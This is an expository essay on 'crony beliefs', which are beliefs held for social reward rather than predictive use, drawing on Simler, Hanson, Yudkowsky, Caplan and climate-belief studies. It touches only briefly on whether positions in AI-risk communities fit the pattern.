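# Crony beliefs: beliefs held for social reward, and whether positions on AI risk are among them

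## Beliefs as predictions and beliefs as social display

A belief can help the person who holds it predict what will happen and choose what to do. It can also improve how other people treat them. Suppose someone believes that a football match starts at three o'clock when it actually starts at two. They arrive an hour late and drop the belief. Suppose they also believe that one political party manages the economy better than its rival. If that is wrong, they will probably never find out, because economies rise and fall for many reasons at once and nobody can rerun the last ten years under the other party. The mistake also has almost no effect on them through their vote, since a single vote so rarely decides an election. But their friends and family may care a good deal which party they favour.

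A person's stakes in a belief are what they personally gain or lose depending on whether it is true. Someone who is wrong about a kick-off time can miss the first half of the match, but being wrong about which party manages the economy better has almost no effect on the person who believes it. The writer and software engineer Kevin Simler and the economist Robin Hanson argue that where personal stakes are low, people often end up with the beliefs that others reward. This is a claim about why people hold beliefs, and the beliefs may still be true. A person who thinks one party manages the economy better because everyone at work thinks so may be right.

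### Beliefs as predictions

In *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on rationality and AI, argues that a belief is worth keeping only if it helps its holder predict what they will observe, a rule known as the anticipated-experience criterion. Two people who argue over whether a tree makes a sound when it falls with nobody near would expect to hear the same thing from a recorder left beside it, so they disagree only about what the word "sound" means. Beliefs about unseen things, such as the strength of gravity, can meet this criterion. Someone who puts gravity at 9.8 metres per second squared, and who thinks a building is 120 metres high, can work out that a bowling ball dropped from the roof will fall for about five seconds (the square root of 2 × 120 ÷ 9.8), and so on which tick of a clock to expect the crash. Yudkowsky contrasts this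 with a student who learns that an invented novelist, Wulky Wilkinsen, is "retropositional" because his books show "alienated resublimation", but whose professor can explain resublimation only as typical of retropositional writers. The student can pass the quiz but has no idea what to expect on opening one of the books. Yudkowsky calls such beliefs "floating" and recommends asking of any belief what it rules out.

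The belief about the two parties can pass this test. A person might infer from it that, averaged over several governments, unemployment will fall further under one party than under the other, and be surprised if it does not. Many people who hold the belief never draw this inference, so whether a belief passes depends on how a person holds it as well as on what it says. A belief can also pass when the person has nothing at stake. An amateur astronomer who believes that a certain star will brighten next year expects a definite observation but loses nothing if the star stays dim.

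One reader replied on LessWrong, the forum that hosts the essay, that beliefs can be useful for more than predicting experiences. The reply, *But why do beliefs need to pay rent in anticipated experiences?*, lists comfort, the approval of other people, and the confidence to act effectively. It is hard to deny that people get these benefits from their beliefs, and Hanson had built an argument on this ten years earlier. Whether people should choose beliefs for these benefits is open to dispute, since someone who picks a belief for comfort may need an accurate one later.

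### Beliefs as social display

In a short essay, *Are Beliefs Like Clothes?* (1997), Hanson argued that beliefs, like clothes, have both a functional and a social role. Clothes keep people warm and dry, protect them from injury and help them carry things. They also show which groups the wearer belongs to, how creative or independent the wearer is, and something of their wealth, profession and status. The milder the climate, the more freely people can dress for appearance. Similarly, beliefs inform a person's choice of actions, and other people notice them and react.

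In Hanson's examples, someone who believes that the local sports team will do well shows an attachment to the place, and someone who believes that a Democrat would make a better president can show that they care about others. A person who thinks UFOs are alien craft can come across as an independent thinker, while a person who thinks they are bunk can come across as scientifically educated. Hanson applies the same analysis to respectable opinions as to eccentric ones, so even a well-supported belief can be held for show.

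In all these cases the belief works as a signal, a visible act or trait whose function is to change how others behave by informing them about the person who has it. Signals are often unreliable in individual cases. When Hanson first posted the essay to the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology, Lee Daniel Crocker objected that people might become active Democrats to seem caring without doing any of the work. Hanson agreed, and answered that different types of people send every signal, so the audience can only respond to the average sender.

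Hanson argued that the social role should dominate when other people care strongly about what one believes on a subject and being wrong does the believer little harm. Both conditions hold for large elections and for abstract questions in philosophy, religion and science. He contrasted these with military missions and engineering projects, where few outsiders monitor what the people involved believe and mistakes hurt those who make them. Hanson opened the essay with a passage from the eighteenth-century chemist Antoine Lavoisier, who observed that experience quickly corrects a child who misjudges which objects are harmful, whereas a false judgment in science does no harm to the person who makes it, so nothing forces them to give it up.

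The comparison leaves some cases undecided. A founder who believes her company will succeed has investors and employees watching her, but she also has her savings in the business. Both the social interest and the penalty are high, and Hanson gave no rule for weighing them against each other. In a later book chapter, *Enhancing Our Truth Orientation* (2009), he emphasized personal stakes, arguing that people want accurate beliefs when they need them to make a good decision, and care mainly about the image a belief projects when the belief has few direct consequences for them.

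The word "functional" can mislead here. Sarah Marr, another reader on the mailing list, pointed out that affecting other people's opinions is a function too. Hanson offered "personal" or "individual" as the opposite of "social", and the revised essay has a note defining "functional" as serving the individual's own purposes. Even that definition is a little loose, because a belief held for its social effects may also benefit the individual by helping them gain friends, a job or a marriage.

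For this reason Hanson did not recommend just teaching people to form more accurate beliefs. Given what people want, he thought it far from obvious that they give the social role of beliefs too much weight. Where mistaken beliefs about politics or UFOs do harm society, he compared them to teenage smoking, which is hard to reduce unless teenagers have another way to look independent and worldly. He also saw promise in institutions such as political parties and academic journals. People can delegate decisions to them, and within them the pressure to fit in might align more closely with the pressure to be right.

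Hanson presented no data for any of this, and he lists the essay under "Half-Baked Ideas" in his work in progress. Researchers can still test one implication. If people hold a belief mainly for show because being wrong does them little harm, then raising the penalty for errors should move their answers towards the evidence.

Yudkowsky took up the clothing comparison in *Belief as Attire* (August 2007), four days after the essay on paying rent. He separates "proper" beliefs, which control what a person anticipates, from "improper" ones, which do not. A proper belief may be badly mistaken, as when a parent really expects prayer to cure a sick baby. One example of an improper belief is what Yudkowsky calls *Belief in Belief*, which he illustrates with Carl Sagan's parable of a person who claims to have a dragon in the garage. When visitors ask to see the dragon, the claimant says it is invisible,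 and when they offer to listen for its breathing, the claimant says it is inaudible. The claimant may think it virtuous to believe in the dragon while not expecting to come across one.

Belief as attire is another improper kind of belief, in which people identify with a group by what they believe, as a priest does by wearing vestments. Yudkowsky's example is how Americans talked about the hijackers of 11 September 2001. He wrote that the hijackers surely saw themselves as heroes, but that anyone who said so in an Alabama bar would sound like a friend of the enemy, and that calling the attack "cowardly" was the American thing to say. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of the post objected that the word also describes the attack, since the victims were civilians who could not fight back. Both readings can be correct, because some speakers may use the word to show loyalty to a group while others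 use it to describe what happened.

Yudkowsky thought belief as attire could explain why people defend improper beliefs so passionately, which belief in belief could not. Someone who has stopped expecting their religion to be true has to work at feeling fervent about it. But people easily feel passionate about belonging to a group and cheering for it, and they then feel as strongly about the group's beliefs. He said this was his impression and that he was no expert.

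Yudkowsky's version is harsher than Hanson's. Hanson described two roles that a single belief can have at once, while Yudkowsky sorted beliefs into classes and suggested that the improper ones are arguably not beliefs at all. Hanson's account handles mixed cases better, and a commenter gave an example from Yudkowsky's own circle. A person might favour cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) after weighing the evidence, or because it is what "Singularitarians" (people who look forward to machines far more intelligent than humans) believe. The commenter granted that the two are not always easy to tell apart. A person could also favour cryonics for both reasons.

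Hanson suggested in the discussion that anyone who feels proud that a belief associates them with a group should become less confident in it. Yudkowsky preferred that they re-examine their reasons, because pride is not evidence about cryonics or anything else. A further reply defended Hanson's cruder correction because re-examining one's reasons is often laborious and unreliable.

### Hidden motives

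Simler and Hanson later applied this kind of explanation to behaviour in general. In *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), they argue that people often act from selfish motives but do better socially if they appear to have nobler ones, and so avoid knowing their own motives too well. Hanson described the book's method in an interview, *Why we have to lie to ourselves* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). For each of ten areas of life, the book starts from the usual account of why people do something, collects facts that fit this account badly, and then proposes another motive that fits them better. Hanson added that the usual account is normally true in part, just as "the dog ate my homework" works as an excuse only because dogs sometimes do eat homework.

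Hanson applies this method to religion. He credits the existing social science of religion with the explanation that people who keep rules about food and dress, and who accept strange doctrines, show their community that they will make sacrifices to belong. Others can then trust them, and Hanson reports that members of more demanding religions do trust one another more and help one another more after a job loss or an illness. He sees two difficulties with the usual account, in which people believe in a god, believe that the god has given commands, and behave accordingly. The first is that most religions in history cared more about whether people performed the rituals than about what they believed. The second is that religious people earn more on average, marry more, live longer, commit less crime and have more friends, which would be odd if they were simply making a mistake about the supernatural.

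The averages are weaker evidence than they may look, because people who join a religion and stay in it may differ from others to begin with, and a benefit of membership need not be anyone's reason for believing. The account does explain why people can keep believing a doctrine despite contrary evidence. Simler and Hanson write that when a group's basic tenets are in question, its members give the most trust to those who stay committed despite that evidence.

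The book's chapter on politics makes a similar point. Citizens say they take part in politics to improve the country, yet many argue fiercely about policies they know little about and dislike any compromise. This makes more sense if political opinions show loyalty to a side. Magnus Vinding, in *"Team Victory" as a Key Hidden Motive*, thinks conflict between coalitions explains more of people's hidden motives than the book allows. On either view, the voter from the opening example may hold an opinion about the parties mostly to win the approval of the people around them, which would make it a crony belief in the sense of Simler's *Crony Beliefs*.

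People disagree about how much behaviour such explanations cover. Asked for a rough estimate in *Robin Hanson on Signaling and Self-Deception* (2018), an episode of the podcast Conversations with Tyler, Hanson said that "well over 90 percent" of human behaviour in a rich society traces back to signalling. He cited no measurement for the figure, and it seems hard to reconcile with his remark about the dog and the homework. Hanson also holds that people buy more medical treatment than improves their health because they want to show that they care about one another. Wiblin asked whether they might simply be making mistakes. Hanson replied that honest mistakes would lead some people to buy too much and others too little, so a consistent excess must have a motive behind it. That reply assumes that people make their mistakes independently. If doctors are good at marketing, as Wiblin suggested,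 everyone could err in the same direction without wanting to impress anybody, and so could voters who all read the same newspaper.

It makes sense to ask the same question about AI risk, because its worst outcomes lie in the future, so opinions about them can't yet be checked, and because many of those who argue about it belong to close communities. These include the "doomers" who expect catastrophe, the accelerationists who want faster progress, and the AI ethicists who put present harms first. Hanson's two conditions, strong social interest and a low personal penalty for error, therefore seem to hold for many of these people.

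## Simler's distinction between merit beliefs and crony beliefs

Simler published *Crony Beliefs* in November 2016. He starts by observing that people find their own beliefs sensible and many of other people's beliefs absurd. Human brains work in much the same way, so whatever leads strangers to believe in astrology, or that aliens built the pyramids, probably affects the beliefs of sensible people too. To explain how, he compares beliefs to the employees of a company.

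Acme Corp. is a property developer in a small town whose city council expects local firms to hire its friends and relatives. Firms that comply get permits and contracts, while firms that refuse face lawsuits and hostile newspaper stories. So Acme hires the mayor's nephew, Robert, as a business analyst, though he is unqualified. Robert makes spreadsheets, attends meetings and draws a salary, and a visitor could easily take him for an ordinary analyst. The visitor would have to watch how the company treats him to find out otherwise. His work is poor, but nobody fires him, and his boss works overtime to make up for it.

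Simler thinks that people keep beliefs for the same two reasons. Some beliefs, which he calls merit beliefs, help a person act successfully, as knowing which plants are poisonous does. Others, which he calls crony beliefs, lead people to treat the believer better. The social pressure can be mild. Simler repeats a story from the economist Russ Roberts about a colleague who argued at a picnic that minimum wage laws can do harm, after which the other guests edged away from him on the blanket. One such reaction is easy to ignore, but Simler expects that someone who often gets it from people whose opinion they value will be tempted to change their mind.

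Because the distinction concerns rewards, beliefs of either kind can be true or false. Simler claims only that merit beliefs are more likely to be true. He also allows that one belief can bring both pragmatic and social rewards. Someone who believes that their team at work is competent can use the belief in deciding whether to stay, and their teammates will trust them more for expressing it. Simler therefore places beliefs along two dimensions, pragmatic value and social value. A merit belief has far more pragmatic than social value, and a crony belief the reverse. The belief about the team has a lot of both, so it fits neither category.

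Simler's definition is ambiguous. He writes that a belief is a crony because of how its holder gets rewarded, but people also get rewarded for things they would have done anyway. If Robert had been the best applicant, Acme would have hired him on merit and still pleased the mayor. Similarly, a biologist whose friends all accept evolution gets their approval for accepting it, but would probably accept it without them. It makes more sense to call a belief a crony only if its holder would weaken or drop it if the social reward stopped. This is much harder to show than that a reward exists.

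### Postures and symptoms

Simler lists six ways in which people use beliefs to posture. They blend in by holding common opinions, or stick out by holding unorthodox ones. They suck up to powerful people or, similarly, show loyalty to a relative or a community, as when a parent insists that their son would never do such a thing. They show off qualities such as cleverness or kindness. They cheerlead by believing what they want others to believe, as when a leader's overconfidence makes followers confident. They also jockey for moral or social high ground, for example by believing that New York is more cultured than San Francisco.

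A list of social motives that includes both blending in and sticking out can explain almost any opinion after the fact, since a popular view fits the first and an unpopular view fits the second. To test such an explanation, a researcher would have to say beforehand which audience a person cares about and what that audience rewards. Simler acknowledges that people have so many audiences and possible motives that nobody can work out from outside what caused a given belief. In *Evidence for epistemic cronyism*, an appendix on his blog, Melting Asphalt, he adds that it is nearly impossible to prove that any particular belief is a crony. He points instead to general evidence that people reason badly in self-serving ways, such as favouring evidence that confirms what they already think and misremembering events to look better. Much of this would look the same if people bent their beliefs for comfort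 rather than for social reward, so it is better evidence of bias than of a social cause.

Simler still thinks people can look for signs of crony beliefs in themselves. If he believes that his daughter's soccer game starts at six and a neighbour tells him that it starts at five, he is grateful for the correction. He expects people to be much more defensive about crony beliefs, which are less likely to survive criticism, and he lists several features that these should tend to have:

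- They are abstract and impractical, so that the holder cannot act on them, or gains nothing personally from acting on them correctly.
- The holder gives them the benefit of the doubt when weighing evidence.
- They are conspicuous, because a belief earns social rewards only if other people hear about it.
- The holder is overconfident, since an audience gives less credit for a wavering commitment.
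- The holder is reluctant to bet on them.
- The holder has strong feelings about them, such as pride in the belief, anguish over changing their mind, or anger at criticism. Simler considers this the most important sign.

Simler derived the list by reasoning from the two kinds of reward and did not check it against data. Every item on it can have other causes. Someone who has just learned that the building is on fire will be eager to talk about it. Someone with all their savings in one company may be anguished to hear that it is failing, although they have a great deal to lose by being wrong. People also turn down bets because they dislike risk, or because the dispute would take thirty years to settle. Simler also counts fear of being wrong among the normal attitudes to a merit belief, so emotion is a doubtful sign of a crony belief.

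Signs of a crony belief are more informative when a person shows them for one belief but not another. If someone readily bets on football but refuses to bet on an election at odds that look good given their stated opinion, a general dislike of risk cannot explain the difference.

### Prediction and personal stakes

The phrase "abstract and impractical" conflates two properties. A belief may predict nothing, which was Yudkowsky's complaint about the "retropositional" novelist, or it may predict a good deal while its holder has nothing to gain or lose by being right. The belief that human activity is warming the climate predicts what thermometers, ice sheets and tide gauges will show, so it easily meets the anticipated-experience criterion. Simler still calls it a crony belief, because few people have much to gain or lose by being right about it.

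| | High personal stakes | Low personal stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts observations | This wild mushroom is safe to eat | The climate will warm by two degrees this century (for most people); a certain star will brighten next year |
| Predicts no observations | A machine that destroys a person and builds an exact copy elsewhere keeps that person alive | A novelist is "retropositional" (for a student who cannot say what the word means) |

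The copy made by the machine would remember the person's whole life and would feel like a survivor, whether or not the original person had died. No observation could settle whether they had, yet the answer matters enormously to anyone about to step into the machine. Such cases are rare, because a fact that matters to someone usually affects something they will observe.

The same belief can be a merit belief for one person and a crony belief for another. Someone who owns a house on a low-lying coast has much more at stake in forecasts of sea level than someone who rents a flat in Denver.

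The table also leaves out social reward, which a crony belief needs. One reader of Simler's essay made this point with Jupiter's Great Red Spot. The belief that the spot is a storm is even harder to act on than a belief about the climate, but nobody would suspect people of holding it to please their friends. Other people's approval can affect a belief when the stakes are low, but on many subjects people don't gain approval for what they believe.

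### A simple model of the trade-off

A small model with invented numbers can illustrate how the two rewards might combine. Let p be the probability that the evidence supports for some claim, and b the probability that a person comes to assign to it. The social reward s is what the person gains from others for each unit of belief. The personal stakes k determine how quickly the penalty for error grows as b moves away from p. The person ends up with the b that maximises

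s·b − k(b − p)²

The slope of this expression is s − 2k(b − p). At the maximum the slope is zero, which gives

b = p + s/(2k)

Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.10, and s is 0.2. Someone with high stakes, k = 10, will believe the claim with probability 0.11. At k = 1 the figure is 0.20, and at k = 0.25 it is 0.50. Once k falls below about 0.11, the formula gives more than 1, meaning that the person is certain. If nobody else cares what the person thinks, as with the Great Red Spot, s is zero and b equals p for any stakes above zero.

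The model also shows how two groups with the same evidence could form different beliefs. Suppose p is 0.5, and one group rewards belief in the claim (s = 0.2) while the other rewards disbelief (s = −0.2). Their members end up at 0.90 and 0.10 if k = 0.25, but at 0.51 and 0.49 if k = 10.

Nobody performs this calculation, but people might get a similar result by reading articles they find agreeable more charitably. The social reward is also unlikely to rise smoothly with b, since many groups care only about which side a person is on. Still, the model shows why an observer who meets someone with b = 0.50 cannot tell whether that person has evidence for 0.10 and an audience that rewards a higher b, or has evidence that supports 0.50. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to change the stakes or the social reward while holding the evidence constant.

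### Caplan's rational irrationality

Fifteen years before Simler's essay, the economist Bryan Caplan built a theory on a similar trade-off in *Rational Ignorance versus Rational Irrationality* (2001). Economists already spoke of rational ignorance, the idea that voters learn little about politics because a single vote almost never changes the result. Caplan thought that ignorance alone could not explain what voters believe. Ignorant people should make errors in all directions and realise that they might be wrong, whereas voters often err in the same direction and feel certain. He proposed that people also choose, in effect, how rational to be, and that they are less rational when their errors do them less harm.

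In *Economists Versus the Public on Economic Policy* and two companion encyclopedia entries, Caplan gives the example of a doctor who would like to believe that he operates just as safely when drunk. Lawsuits and lost patients would make that belief very expensive, but the same doctor can vote on the basis of foolish economic ideas at almost no expense. Caplan draws this as a demand curve, with the material cost of irrational beliefs as the price and the amount of irrationality as the quantity. The curve slopes downwards, so people demand more irrationality as the price falls, whereas standard economic theory assumes that they demand none at any price.

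He also works through a case with numbers. Suppose that tariffs make every voter $1,000 worse off, but that each voter gets $10 worth of satisfaction from believing that tariffs are good for the economy. If q is the probability that one vote decides the election, the belief is worth having whenever

−1,000q + 10 > 0

which holds whenever q is below 1%. In a large election q is far smaller than that. Every voter therefore believes in tariffs and votes for them, and each ends up $990 worse off.

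Caplan's voters hold their beliefs because the beliefs feel good, while Simler's believers hold theirs because other people approve. The s in the model could stand for either benefit. The difference matters for private beliefs, which can comfort people without winning anyone's approval. Simler claims that social incentives are at the root of all our biggest thinking errors. He suggests that an equally intelligent species with no social life would make only small, random mistakes. He admits that he has little confidence in this, and it does look too strong. A climber might persuade herself that a route is safer than it is just to stay calm. When the economist Arnold Kling discussed the essay in his blog post *Two Types of Beliefs*, a reader raised the case of people who believe in an afterlife because it helps them cope. Simler himself gives a counterexample in an endnote. People who hear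 a strange noise in the woods tend to think of a person or an animal, although it is probably the wind, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed predator. A solitary species would make the same systematic mistake.

Simler's version is less vulnerable to an objection that the economist Tyler Cowen raised against Caplan. In Overcoming Bias' *Myth of the Rational Academic*, Hanson quotes Cowen's observation that many people believe in astrology but few demand that their leaders use it. Cowen asked what stops voters from indulging in irrational political beliefs without limit if those beliefs have almost no consequences for the voters who hold them. If the reward is other people's approval, people will be irrational mainly where their group approves of it, and no large political party rewards its supporters for wanting astrologers in government. This doesn't explain why groups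 reward the particular beliefs they do.

Caplan and Simler agree that people sincerely hold crony beliefs. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, Caplan describes biased partisans as intellectually lazy. He thinks they believe what they tell survey researchers, but reason with more discipline when mistakes have worse consequences for them. Simler thinks it is often easier to believe a convenient falsehood than to keep lying about it.

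### Whether there are two kinds of belief

Another of Simler's readers argued that merit beliefs and crony beliefs are both special cases of something more general. On this view, even beliefs that do not look social can come from a strategy for winning other people's regard, sometimes one the person learned in childhood and no longer notices.

The reader's main example is someone who felt a deep need to believe in free will, though they thought it made no intellectual sense. This person remembered that their parents had praised them for Cs earned through hard work but never for easy As. The person had concluded that only hard work mattered, that work counted as hard only if they had chosen it, and that they could choose only if they had free will. The reader suggested imagining parents who were happy with the report card whatever the grades and however they were earned. The person cried and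 said the need to do everything the hard way had gone.

This belief lacked most of Simler's symptoms, since the person kept it apart from the rest of their thinking and had no present group to please. If the story is right, the approval that sustains a belief can come from people who are remembered or imagined. But a sceptical commenter pointed out that the story rests on one person's recollection and on relief that could have had other causes. A broader idea of social strategy is also harder to refute, because almost any belief can be connected to a childhood wish for praise. The disagreement with Simler over whether there are two separate kinds of belief is small, since his two-dimensional space already allows beliefs to differ by degrees and he uses the two names only for the clear cases.

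### The accusation about climate beliefs

Late in the essay, Simler accuses the reader of holding a crony belief about climate change. He does not care whether the reader accepts the scientific consensus or thinks it is a hoax. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. A belief is a crony if its rewards come from other people's opinion of the holder, and not from acting on it successfully.
2. Almost nobody can take an action that will turn out better or worse for them personally depending on whether their belief about climate change is true.
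3. Other people do judge them for what they say about the climate.
4. Therefore their belief about climate change is a crony, unless they are radically uncertain.

Simler's accusation is that the belief is held for social reward, not that it is false, so he does not accept careful reasoning or sincerity as a defence. He makes the same accusation about beliefs on gun control, whether God approves of birth control, whether animals should have legal rights, and whether one is a good person.

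Simler mentions a few exceptions to the claim that people cannot act on their climate beliefs. One is a person near the Florida coast who moves inland to avoid future floods, though Simler wonders whether any such person exists. Bernstein, Billings and colleagues (2021), in *Partisan Residential Sorting on Climate Change Risk*, offer evidence that such people exist. They matched American voter registrations to property records and compared homes in the same zip code, at similar elevations and distances from the coast, that differed in their exposure to rising seas. Republicans were more likely than independents to own the exposed homes, and Democrats were less likely. The gap between the parties was more than five percentage points, and it more than doubled between 2012 and 2018.

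Bernstein and colleagues found the gap among owners, including those who do not live in the property, but not among renters, who can leave before the water arrives. The gap also followed long-run exposure rather than current flood risk. Both patterns make it less likely that Republicans simply like something else about exposed houses, and more likely that some people act on their climate beliefs when buying the most expensive thing they own. The findings do not show which party is right about the risk, since exposed homes sell at a discount that may make up for it. They also do not show where the buyers got their beliefs. A Democrat could have picked up a worry about sea level from friends and then acted on it when buying a house.

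In *Participating in a climate prediction market can increase concern about global warming*, Cerf, Matz and Maciver gave people money to bet on the climate. Their first study had 143 American participants, of whom 70 said that global warming was happening and 73 said that it was not. About half of each group received $20 to bet on outcomes such as the average October temperature in the northern hemisphere. After about a month, the bettors were on average no more concerned about climate change than the people who had not bet. Those who won more bets became more concerned, and those who did badly became less concerned. Sceptics won about as many bets as believers, although the groups were small.

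In the second study, Cerf and colleagues analysed results from 664 people with less extreme views, who were offered one new bet a day for 35 days, either on the climate or on sports and entertainment. On average, they each placed about 16 bets. The climate bettors ended up slightly more concerned about the climate than the others, by 0.08 standard deviations. The effect on their knowledge was much larger, and they answered about 1.6 more questions correctly on a 20-question climate test. So people can be given a stake in the subject, and they learn about it when they have one. But these bets settled within days or weeks, whereas most disputes about climate change concern causes and the distant future. The option to bet also does little to weaken Simler's accusation against people who never bet. His second step is false if it means that no suitable action exists, but close to true if it means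 that few people take one.

A further objection is that people may form accurate beliefs out of habit, even when they have nothing at stake. The philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi, in *Socially Motivated Belief and Its Epistemic Discontents*, finds such habits plausible because nobody can tell in advance which facts will be useful. A person who was careless about facts with no immediate use would often regret it. Such habits would explain why people are mostly right about Jupiter, and in the model they would keep k above zero on every subject.

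Joshi nonetheless expects the habit to give way on political questions. Being wrong about climate change does an individual almost no harm, because one person cannot alter what society does and bears only a fraction of the damage if society errs. But friends and colleagues may watch closely which side that person takes. There is some evidence that reasoning ability does not protect people from this pressure. The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group that studies disputes over risk, found that Americans with the most scientific literacy and technical reasoning skill were the most polarised about climate change. The researchers think people use their ability to reach their own group's conclusion. The finding could also mean that people who read more about a subject become more confident in whatever their trusted sources told them.

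Dan Kahan, a legal scholar who worked on that project, thinks people reason both to learn what scientists know and to be the kind of person their community values. In *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem*, he illustrates this with a survey question about whether humans developed from earlier species. Among Americans with average science comprehension, relatively religious people had about a 30% chance of answering yes, compared with 80% for non-religious people. The gap disappeared when the question began with "according to the theory of evolution". He reports that people of different cultural backgrounds similarly disagree very little about what climate scientists have found. If so, survey answers about the climate may reveal more about people's loyalties than about their knowledge, and Simler's accusation may apply more to what people say in surveys than to what they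 know.

People might also care about the truth for its own sake. Simler's two kinds of reward do not include this motive, which would work like an extra personal stake. Someone who hates being wrong about anything has a reason to form accurate beliefs about the climate even if nobody will ever find out. Feeling sincere is poor evidence of such a motive, because on Simler's account people with crony beliefs feel sincere too. Changing one's mind is better evidence, though not when someone moves to a new city and adopts the views of new friends, as Simler would predict. It is harder for him to explain why someone would come round to a view that their friends dislike and that wins them no new friends.

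Some experimental results suggest that people do not always change their climate beliefs when it would suit them. Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024), in *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, studied 4,000 American adults. One group could take a $20 donation away from a climate charity and keep the money, and about 41% did. Participants then guessed how many of 100 climate scientists doubt that humans are the main cause of global warming. Someone who has just taken money from a climate charity has a motive to think that many scientists doubt this. The average guess was 33 in this group and 36 in a control group that could only divide the money between two charities. Chance could easily explain a difference of this size.

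In that test, accurate guesses also earned money, which may have discouraged self-deception. Stoetzer and Zimmermann ran another in which people chose between a scientifically accurate video and one that played down climate change. Again, they found no sign that people who could keep the donation preferred the slanted video. In both tests, the motive for self-deception was to excuse one's own selfishness, and neither offered a group's approval. The University of Bonn (2024) similarly noted when it announced the study that some people may partly define themselves by not believing in climate change. The study therefore counts against one comfort-based explanation of climate denial but did not test Simler's social explanation.

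The writer Tim Harford, quoted in UnHerd, says that being wrong about the climate has almost no practical consequences for nearly everyone, with exceptions such as the president of China. Insurers and climate scientists are exceptions too. A scientist whose models keep failing against measurements can lose grants and reputation. However, other scientists decide who gets the grants, so the scientist's practical and social rewards come together. How far this favours accuracy depends on how well the other scientists can tell good work from bad.

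Experts' stakes in being right also affect what laypeople believe. If a layperson believes in global warming because their friends respect climate scientists, the social reward draws them towards the conclusions of people who had reasons to be careful. Similarly, someone who hires the mayor's nephew may get a decent engineer if the mayor has sent all his relatives to a good engineering school.

Simler's conclusion does not follow from his premises even when they are true. A belief with low personal stakes has little pragmatic value, but his definition of a crony belief also requires its social value to far exceed its pragmatic value. A person whose friends never discuss the climate gets little of either from a belief about it. His exception for the radically uncertain is also odd, since some groups admire people who refuse to take sides, and their members could be uncertain to win that admiration.

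Joshi recommends being suspicious of a belief when being wrong about it has few consequences for the believer, when the believer's community rewards or punishes people for their view of it, and when it is hard to verify. Simler's argument lacks the third condition, which matters because social pressure has less effect on beliefs that are easy to verify. It is very hard to convince oneself that two plus two is five, but someone who wants to believe that a particular policy is the main cause of income inequality can usually find supporting evidence. Most people's views on climate change meet all three conditions, which gives them a reason to recheck their evidence, though they may find that it is good.

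### A community that rewards accuracy

Simler doubts that people can get rid of crony beliefs just by learning to think critically. He imagines an Acme executive who notices that Robert and others like him do poor work and, not knowing why the company keeps them, introduces performance reviews and training seminars. Either the company fires the cronies and the council punishes it, or the other managers have to work even harder to protect them. Simler expects that someone who learns to reason better among the same friends will likewise either give up the crony beliefs and lose socially, or feel more conflict in defending them. In an endnote, he allows that individual training could help if people have reasoned badly under social pressure for so long that they cannot reason well even without it.

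Simler's remedy is to change what other people reward. If everyone around a person judged them only by the accuracy of their beliefs, they would have no social reason to believe anything false. He gives the LessWrong community as an example of people who have agreed to judge one another by accuracy, or at least by behaviors that "correlate with accuracy".

On many questions nobody can yet tell who is right, so members have to judge one another by other signs, such as giving probabilities, citing studies, conceding points and staying calm. These habits probably do help people reach the truth, but people can also learn them as manners, and those who do will look accurate whether or not they are.

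Another of Simler's readers thought the problem was worse than this. Members of a group believe their own views are true, so when they try to reward accuracy they will reward agreement with themselves. In the model, the earlier person with weak stakes (k = 0.25) and evidence for 0.10 believed the claim with probability 0.50 because of a social reward. If this person joins a group that penalises distance from the evidence three times as strongly as their personal stakes do, the total penalty rises to 1 and b falls to 0.20, even if the old social reward continues. But if the members cannot see what the evidence supports, and penalise distance from their own shared estimate of 0.60, then even without the old reward b is the weighted average 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.60, or about 0.48. The person is almost as far from the evidence as before, even though the group sincerely tries to reward accuracy.

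Kling asked what outsiders should make of such groups. He imagined two economists, one at Yale and one at George Mason University, who disagree though each is convinced that their own department rewards good thinking. He guessed that Simler would want both departments to reward people for having low confidence, and asked what should happen if neither does this well. Rewarding low confidence would also have drawbacks, because some beliefs deserve high confidence and anyone can learn to sound doubtful.

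The departments could do better where their members can agree in advance on what observation would settle a question, and keep a record of who predicted what. The members would then be rewarding something they can all check. This works well for predictions of next year's inflation rate but much less well for claims about the end of the century, because a department will have hired, promoted and retired its members long before anyone knows which of them were right.

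## Why people might hold such beliefs instead of lying

Other people see only what a believer says and does, so someone could tell friends what they want to hear and privately believe whatever the evidence supports. That person would get their approval and still have an accurate belief to rely on when it mattered.

Hanson saw that his comparison between beliefs and clothes depends on lying being difficult. If people could hide a parka under a bikini, he wrote, bikinis might be in fashion in the Arctic, because nobody there would have to choose between looking good and staying warm. Likewise, if people could choose what they say and do independently of what they believe, they would never need to believe anything but their best estimate of how things are. Hanson thought people typically find it hard to say one thing and believe another, though he did not explain why in the essay.

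Joshi gives several reasons. Listeners may notice insincerity in a speaker's face or voice. People who hide their opinions have to keep checking who is in the room and remember two stories. Most people also like to think of themselves as honest, so they feel uncomfortable saying things they don't believe. These problems matter little for a polite remark to a stranger, but keeping up a pretense in a marriage or a workplace could be exhausting.

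The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers argued that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better. Liars may hesitate or look nervous, but people who believe the falsehood have nothing to hide. *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) adds that self-deceivers avoid the mental effort of keeping up a lie, and that others may punish them less if the truth comes out. People who overrate themselves can also show more confidence than is warranted, which brings many social advantages.

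It seems odd that one person could be both deceiver and deceived, since a deceiver has to know the truth. Von Hippel and Trivers answer that the mind is divided, so someone can have an accurate memory or attitude unconsciously and a false one consciously. People can also mislead themselves without knowing the truth either consciously or unconsciously, as when an author who fears a bad review leaves it unread.

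The psychologist Aldert Vrij (2011) objected that people who believe their own stories are not lying, and that research contradicts the claim that people are good at detecting lies. If liars rarely get caught, people can hide what they really believe fairly easily. This objection has less force when a person repeats a claim to people who know them well, because a longtime colleague may notice inconsistencies without having to read the person's face. The objection also doesn't address the mental effort people save by believing what they say.

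### When believing is easier than lying

In his appendix on Melting Asphalt, Simler writes that crony beliefs "pollute our minds, whereas lies pollute our conversations". He thinks four factors determine whether a crony belief or a lie serves a person better: how complex the deception is, how closely others are watching, how far the claim conflicts with the person's other beliefs, and whether they will have to act on it. One of his examples is the idea that chief executives are overpaid. A new teacher might join a school where everyone in the staffroom thinks so, while she suspects most executives are worth the money.

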